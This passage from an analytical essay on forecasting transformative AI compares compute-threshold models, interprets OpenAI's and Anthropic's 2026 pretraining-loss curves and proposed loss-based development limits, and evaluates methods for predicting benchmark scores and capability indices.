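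David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, also pointed out that the model ties its threshold to 2020 without good grounds. To estimate how far AI falls short of the brain, Cotra used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But the model treats the result as the requirement with 2020 algorithms and subtracts all later progress from it. If the starting point is off by twenty years, the threshold shifts by 2.3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate of 30% algorithmic progress a year, and by 9.5 if progress is threefold a year. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes this part of the threshold less reliable.

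### How far an uncertain threshold spreads the date

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster of transformative AI, stated his threshold and its uncertainty separately, so the formula for the variance of the arrival date is easy to apply to his forecast. In 2023 he centred the threshold on about 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He reached this figure by lowering an initial estimate by a few orders of magnitude, because he regarded that estimate as an upper bound.

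If the trend is known exactly, the formula divides those three orders of magnitude by the yearly growth, also measured in orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the date has a standard deviation of 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly the rate if compute kept growing but algorithms stopped improving, the standard deviation is 3 ÷ 0.65 = 4.6 years.

Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 6.7 orders of magnitude less than Barnett's central threshold. Training compute would reach that threshold by late 2029 if it grew tenfold a year and by 2033 if it grew 4.5-fold. Allowing for yearly noise of 0.2 orders of magnitude and for error in a slope estimated from fifteen years of data raises the standard deviation of the arrival date only to 3.1 years for the faster growth and 4.8 years for the slower. Barnett's own median in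 2023 was later, 20 to 30 years away, because he also allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in the model.

If transformative AI follows promptly once a developer reaches the compute threshold, its absence so far is evidence that the threshold is higher than the compute already used. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since GPT-4, it reached about 10²⁹ operations in late 2026, one standard deviation below Barnett's centre. Ruling out thresholds below that point, which hold 16% of a normal distribution's probability, raises the average threshold by 0.9 orders of magnitude and narrows the standard deviation from 3 to 2.4. The centre of the forecast then moves later by most of a year, and the spread shrinks by more than half a year.

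### Does the brain say anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay written as a fictional dialogue. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. They know much less about how brains and future AI use computation, but Yudkowsky argued that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that this ignorance does not make the comparison any better.

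In statistical terms, he was denying that the brain's computation is correlated with the training requirement of the first transformative AI. If the two are independent, measuring the brain more precisely doesn't narrow the estimate of the training requirement. Adding more anchors doesn't help either, unless at least one of them is related to how developers will build the AI.

Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for the same result. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 should then have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021 with 50 times the compute. He thought this was plainly false. He expected developers to reach human-level AI by a different route, and probably sooner than Cotra predicted.

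Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the calculation does not depend on developers taking the route it describes. Once a project can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, someone will probably do that or find something cheaper. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on the arrival date, even if the first method to succeed has nothing in common with the brain. On this view, the brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for intelligence, though AI need not use the same amount.

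Yudkowsky answered that such a limit holds only if brute force works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Later evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten finds that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by early 2026. It counts the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering as a smaller change, though Cotra's calculation had no separate term for the computation models use after training.

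Karnofsky's defence supports only an upper limit of 2050, which is a weaker claim than Cotra's median. That limit is compatible with transformative AI in 2030 and gives no reason to put half the probability after 2050. Cotra thought that routes needing less compute would make her estimates too late, but that missing data, regulation and other obstacles could make them too early. She weighed these considerations informally and treated the result as a central estimate, so the median depended on her judgement as well as the compute calculation. Yudkowsky gave no comparable calculation, but his expectation that 2050 was too late looks right so far.

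Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Karnofsky thought the match was weaker than Yudkowsky suggested, and said that people who used the report had reached medians from under 15 years to his own 40. That range counts against the idea that the method automatically gives thirty years, and shows how much each person's date depended on judgements outside the compute calculation.

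### Fundamentals or present capabilities

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, defends starting from the brain by arguing that the alternative, extrapolating from what AI can already do, has worked poorly. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in the previous twenty years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and reading comprehension, so extrapolating from it would have missed them.

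Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, keeps the 23% of those worth automating, and assumes a cost saving of about 15% on each. Erdil argues that this is reasonable for slightly better language models but leaves out tasks that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

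Erdil's own forecast starts from the resources that the human brain shows are sufficient: about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run, about 10²⁴ operations of lifetime learning, and the data that a person encounters while growing up. By early 2025, AI developers already had these resources for most tasks but lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. Erdil assumes that the search for such an algorithm is equally likely to end at any order of magnitude between the total compute developers have used so far (somewhere from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵ operations.

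If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil halves the upper figure to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then says, without giving a number, that the true probability should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

This forecast avoids the mistake of assuming that AI will never learn anything new, but its threshold is even vaguer than Barnett's. Spreading the probability evenly over 15 orders of magnitude gives a standard deviation of 4.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 for Barnett's. The 20% also depends on every order of magnitude being equally likely, which nothing about the brain establishes.

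Erdil limits the argument to tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very poorly, such as much of robotics at the time. He thinks that once AI is minimally competent at a task, extrapolating from its performance is often more reliable. By that rule, a forecaster should rely less on comparisons with the brain as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

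## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting unseen text, is one step closer to the outcome than training compute. Forecasts based on it start from something models have learned to do and need no estimate of the brain. For years it was also among the most predictable quantities in AI. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years while its models became much more capable. Then, in 2026, the loss began to fall several times faster than before.

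### Scaling laws

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

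Scaling laws describe how this number falls as training runs grow. As the podcast CoRecursive recounts, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss follows a power law in compute, in the amount of training data and in the number of parameters. For compute, the law is

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is training compute and *a* and *α* are constants. If both axes are logarithmic, this is a straight line with slope −*α*. With *α* at 0.05, roughly what they found for compute, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Later versions add a constant for the part of a text that nobody could predict, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives a variable.

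Loss is easier to predict than a benchmark score, partly because it averages over many tokens. It therefore changes smoothly, while a score may jump once a model starts getting whole problems right. Models also can't max out loss, whereas many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Developers can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool for this purpose.

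Scaling laws relate loss to compute, so a forecaster who wants a date also has to know how fast compute will grow. If it grows fourfold a year and *α* is 0.05, loss falls by 6.7% a year. Starting from 0.91, loss falls by about 0.06 in the first year and slightly less in each year after. As long as compute grows steadily, the yearly fall in loss shrinks gradually and cannot suddenly get larger.

### The break in OpenAI's record

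On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

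Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

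The factor of seven is uncertain. METR's updated analysis gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later line covers less than a year of releases. The earlier line fits its own period badly, since the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already 0.08, about as much as the line falls between 2022 and February 2026. Nearly all of the decline before the break came in that drop. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older.

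Someone who extended the slower line at the end of 2025, starting from a loss of about 0.9, would have expected a loss of 0.76 in about 2032. OpenAI reached it in 2026. The forecast would have failed even if the scaling law held perfectly. The law has a long record of relating loss to the size of a training run, but it does not make either one change steadily over time, because that also depends on what OpenAI chooses to train.

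### Explanations for the break

AI may have made OpenAI's research faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI's researchers use similar AI tools. But doubling the pace of research would not by itself make loss fall four to ten times faster. Pachocki also expects the big effect to come later. He thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably happen as soon as 2027.

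gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, attributes the break to ordinary human research and a catch-up in scale. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to train much larger base models. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing power that it had not previously been able to use for pretraining. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for a further increase in scale. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

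GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors, supports gw's account. OpenAI released it in February 2025, a year before the break, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI could already lower its loss by training a bigger model, and the flat stretch occurred partly because its next several models were smaller.

A rough calculation supports this. If compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a scaling law with *α* at 0.05 would have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.71 by November 2026, which is below the actual 0.76. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent for its code, and a smaller one could put the predicted loss above the actual one. But if *α* is 0.05, the fast fall of 2026 only partly makes up for the slow years before it, and faster research isn't needed to explain it.

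Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, scale would explain the break, and if they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better algorithms or data. Even that chart could mislead, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that discovers such techniques while its large runs are failing sees little benefit until it fixes those runs. The gains from two years of research then arrive together with the gains from extra compute, and no chart of past models can show how much each contributed.

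Davidson suggests an experiment to measure the gain from algorithms alone. The developer would train a model with the new algorithms but the previous year's amount of compute, then work out how much compute the old algorithms would need to match it. The gain is the ratio of the second amount of compute to the first. OpenAI could do this for the 2023 and 2026 algorithms, but the result would not show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

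### Could the break be a measurement error?

OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o used its successor, o200k, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. A tokenizer with longer tokens divides the same text into fewer tokens. If a file has 5% fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the average loss per token rises by about 5%. That would raise a loss of 0.91 to 0.96, hiding more than two years of improvement at the slower rate. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem.

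The tokenizer change could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, but not a fall that began in February 2026, two years after the change, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Correcting for the change would probably make the earlier line steeper and the break smaller, without removing the break.

Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and criticised the use of code as the test text. Developers have put more code into training, so recent models might predict code much better without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures were strongly correlated and gave nearly the same estimate of how loss relates to capability. This makes Ord's objection to code less worrying, though Ivanov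 could not test OpenAI's models or its code.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. This matters less than it would for a benchmark whose questions change each year, because every model predicts the same code, so much of the sampling error cancels out in comparisons between two models.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, provides an independent check on OpenAI's because a quirk of OpenAI's tokenizer or code would not affect it. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels cannot be compared. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It says part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If both companies sped up somewhat, and OpenAI sped up much more after stalling, catch-up probably accounts for most of OpenAI's extra acceleration.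 AI-assisted research could account for some of the acceleration they share.

### The same loss, a different model

The flat part of OpenAI's record matters at least as much for forecasting as the break. GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3, from April 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose frontier has risen by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about sixteen months of progress. The gain came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki notes that this kind of reasoning does not lower a model's loss.

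OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models learned to reason and to do long programming tasks. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed this progress. Loss and capabilities sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. In 2026, loss broke from its trend, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break.

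Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on December 5. As Techkoll describes their note, a model's score depends on how well it predicts text and on how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. Both indices let models write at length, so models can score higher by using those extra tokens better, even if loss doesn't change. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from longer reasoning up to 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, the index could have risen at a steady rate. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits what happened, but testing it would require scores for each model at several fixed lengths of reasoning.

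Ivanov measured how much capability rises when loss does not change. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and the fitted equation was of the form

index score = constant − *b* × loss + 6.9 × years.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

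The link between loss and capability therefore drifts. A forecaster who worked out in 2025 what loss an ability required, and then predicted when models would reach that loss, would expect the ability too late, because each year models can do the same things at a higher loss. Correcting for the average drift helps, but its interval of ±2.1 points a year adds up to ±10.5 points over five years, or about nine months of progress at the open-weight pace.

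Even the correction would have failed for GPT-4o and o3. They came out eleven months apart, and the equation predicts a gain of about 6 points over that time at constant loss, but the actual gain was 22. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so the equation describes gradual improvement after the change that made o3 so much better than GPT-4o, and it can't predict another change like that.

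### From loss to particular abilities

Pachocki nevertheless believes that better prediction drives progress in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers' techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it, because only the predictor's errors need to be stored. To compress a large and varied body of text, a model has to find the patterns that produced it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that trained GPT-4.5 reasoned the same way and trusted loss more than tests of particular tasks. On this view, a small fall in loss can greatly change what a model can do.

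The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is compatible with this. Reinforcement learning may bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, and a better base model may have more of them to bring out. If so, a forecaster can use loss to judge a model's potential, but when developers turn that potential into working abilities depends on other research.

When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Outsiders could hardly have done so on OpenAI's scale, because the company had kept the test set and scores private, but his point applies to any loss scale. Scaling laws predict how much ten times the compute will lower the loss, not which capabilities will appear at that loss. OpenAI learned that groundbreaking mathematics begins at 0.76 by training the model.

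Pachocki has now made a prediction of this kind, saying that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities as models enter the range from about 0.70 to 0.68. He does not mean transformative AI as defined by its effect on the world, and his wording is too loose to score easily, but the prediction does give a threshold we can use to calculate a date. The table starts from 0.76 in November 2026.

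| If loss now falls | Because | It goes from 0.70 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year | The pace since February 2026 continues | April to May 2027 |
| 6.7% a year, or about 0.05 | The catch-up is over, and compute grows fourfold a year with *α* at 0.05 | Early to mid-2028 |
| 0.022 a year | The pace returns to that of 2022–2025 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |

The choice of trend moves the date by about three years, much more than the width of Pachocki's range does. In the compute forecasts, by contrast, the trend hardly mattered and the threshold accounted for nearly all of the uncertainty. If gw is right about the cause of the break, the middle row is the most plausible of the three. AI-assisted research would make the first row, or something faster, more likely. If the range is wrong for the capabilities Pachocki has in mind, all three rows are wrong.

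### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute. Tenobrus's reason was that a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company with better algorithms could stay under a compute limit and still train a much stronger model, but the improvement would show in the model's loss.

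Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal with almost no change in loss, so the limit would leave out much of what makes models capable. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, according to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's position. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

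Loss can mislead. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. A developer could presumably find subtler ways to make a base model score badly on the test text and then undo the damage in later training. Regulators would also need to agree on the text and on how to correct for tokenizers before they could hold two companies to the same number. Mowshowitz would start by just asking every company to publish its scores, even if outsiders can only compare models from the same company.

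If the drift Ivanov measured carried over to the leading companies, holding loss fixed would slow progress to about half its original pace at best, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that it may not carry over. The 19 models date from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and the stages after it, but a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put all of its researchers and chips into the later stages.

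## Predicting benchmark scores directly or through an intermediate measure

A forecast that predicts loss from compute and then ability from loss has an extra step, and each step adds its own error. Researchers can test whether an intermediate measure such as loss improves the forecast by predicting the same benchmark scores with and without it and comparing the errors.

### Six routes to a score

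Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 38 language models and six benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They used either training compute or release date to predict scores in three ways: directly, through Elo ratings, and through a principal component. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The principal component is a weighted sum of a model's scores on the benchmarks other than the one being predicted, with the weights that best capture the differences between models.

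The direct routes fit an S-shaped curve,

score = *σ*(*ax* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)),

and *x* is the release date or the logarithm of compute. The other routes first fit a straight line from *x* to the intermediate measure, *z* = *cx* + *d*, and then an S-curve from that measure to the score, *σ*(*ez* + *f*).

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had outscored. An error of 0.1 in the table is ten percentage points.

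| Route | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

When forecasts started from release date, the principal component cut the error by a third and Elo cut it by a quarter. When they started from compute, the principal component reduced the error slightly, but Elo increased it by two thirds.

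The extra step doesn't make the curve more flexible. Substituting the line into the S-curve gives *σ*(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which has the same form as the direct route, with *a* = *ec* and *b* = *ed* + *f*. The two routes differ only in the data used to estimate *a* and *b*. The direct route uses only the frontier models' scores on one benchmark, often a handful of points. The route through an intermediate measure fits the line to a broader indicator of ability, and the S-curve to data from every model, including those behind the frontier. These additional data help if they reflect the same relation that holds at the frontier, but can mislead otherwise.

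In the worst route, the weak step was probably from compute to Elo. Pimpale and colleagues could predict a model's scores from its actual Elo rating with an error of only 0.080, and the fairly successful route from release date used the same step from Elo to scores. One plausible explanation is that people's preferences depend heavily on how a company trains its model to converse, which improves over time and takes little compute. Release date would then capture improvements that compute misses. The line from compute to Elo still fitted the frontier models well, explaining over 91% of the variation, so a close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast.

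The test had very little data. Some of its windows covered only two months, and it skipped any window without a frontier model. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is too small to show which of the two measures is better, and one bad window could account for much of the 0.197. A test over a few months also doesn't show which route would do best several years ahead.

### When a direct forecast does better

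Researchers at Apple got the opposite result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models with a single recipe at 48 levels of compute. They fitted formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their direct formula was

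−ln(score) = *A*/*C*^*α*,

where *C* is training compute and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. It missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while routes through a measure of loss missed by 4.4 to 4.7. They blame compounding errors: a small mistake in predicting the loss turns into a larger one in the score.

The two results are compatible. When dozens of training runs use one recipe, the relation between compute and scores already has little noise, so an intermediate measure adds a second fit but little information. Pimpale and colleagues had a few frontier models from companies with different methods, so the extra data mattered more. Forecasts of transformative AI are closer to that second situation.

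The direct formula also needs scores that have begun to rise. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, because those scores were too noisy. But a forecaster may care most about abilities that current models lack entirely, where every score is near zero.

For such cases, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use easier versions of the benchmark as the intermediate measure. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. They then fit one curve to scores as a function of both compute and help, and use it to predict a larger model's score without help. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The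 prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while extrapolating the unaided scores gave a figure 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Hints work well as an intermediate measure because the problems stay the same and only the difficulty changes. But the method requires existing solutions or a stronger model. It is therefore useful to a company planning its next training run, but much less useful for predicting when AI will do something nobody has yet done.

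### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast future scores using the route from release date through Elo. They chose it even though it came second in their backtest, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, while nearly all of those models have Elo ratings. One target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects in which a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests.

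They forecast a score of 54% in January 2026 for models with simple prompts and tools, and 87% with strong elicitation, which means using specialised prompts, better tools or repeated attempts to get the best out of a model. The 54% forecast was too low, since GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, scored 59.9% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* with little more than a command line. The 87% forecast was too high, since the best results that developers had announced by then, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5, were a little over 80%. Strong elicitation therefore added at most about 20 points, rather than the forecast 33.

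Reasoning models probably explain the first error. They had learned to plan and check their work without elaborate prompts, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came almost entirely from older kinds of model. The second error may have more to do with the benchmark. The forecast assumed that scores could approach 100%, but Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, so a model that solved every sound task might score only 90% to 95%.

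The same method predicted a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, it predicted that AI would match the human experts around December 2026. Although that benchmark has a clear threshold, the interval spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

A benchmark can also become a worse measure of progress before the date of a forecast like this. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier, because of its test design and contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or answers in training. A score of 90% meant less by the time anyone could check the March forecast than it had when Pimpale and colleagues chose it.

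### One index from many benchmarks

Since individual benchmarks wear out so quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them into one longer record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)).

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α*_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

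Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested only on an easy benchmark and the other only on a hard one, scores from models tested on both show how much harder the second is. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

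The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

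The calculation uses no dates, but the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line from 2023. It increased by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the published scale.

In their backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. This was a hard test because they deliberately chose a cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, and every later record-setting model was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but this was one forecast over one year, and the underestimate was larger when they included the sparse data from before 2023.

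### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI later fitted two connected lines to the index for models released from December 2021 to December 2025. The best scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier line past April 2024 would have been 14 points too low after two years, which is 11 months of progress at the new pace.

This result is based on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Those dates are slightly too early for reasoning models to be the cause, since OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. However, the fit may have placed the speed-up too early. It uses two connected lines, which can't show a sudden jump, so if capability jumped when reasoning models appeared, the best fit would get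 steeper before then.

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It backtested each curve, mainly over the six months after the fitted data ended. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be.

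On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily go undetected. The three measures that sped up mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Skills without such checks may not have sped up equally.

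Ho and colleagues also tested whether their index could give early warning of another acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace within two or three months if all models sped up. But it also signaled an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. In the real data, it showed a 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024, just below their twofold threshold for an alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the pace hasn't changed.

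### Units that depend on the curve

Comparing the pace of progress before and after 2024 assumes that one point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. The scores alone can't establish that, because the size of a point depends on the curve used to convert scores into capability. With the S-curve and a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. With a straight line, the first rise counts about one and a half times as much as the second.

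Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The data give almost no reason to prefer either. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models, and many rescalings that preserve that order would bend a straight trend. For example, the logarithm of time horizon rises roughly in line with the index, so progress that follows a straight line on the index is exponential when measured by time horizon.

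Agreement between measures may be partly an artefact too. From 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If these benchmarks tilted the index towards those skills, the newest models would seem to improve faster than they did overall. Other measures that rely on similar tasks could show the same false break in the trend, so they would not independently confirm it. WeirdML's steady trend fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's view that developers trained less for the kind of task WeirdML uses.

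Checks by Ho and colleagues suggest that the choice of benchmarks has a limited effect on their results. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly slope stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they don't. That difference equals two to three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. But all these checks use the S-curve, so they do not show that its units are the right ones.

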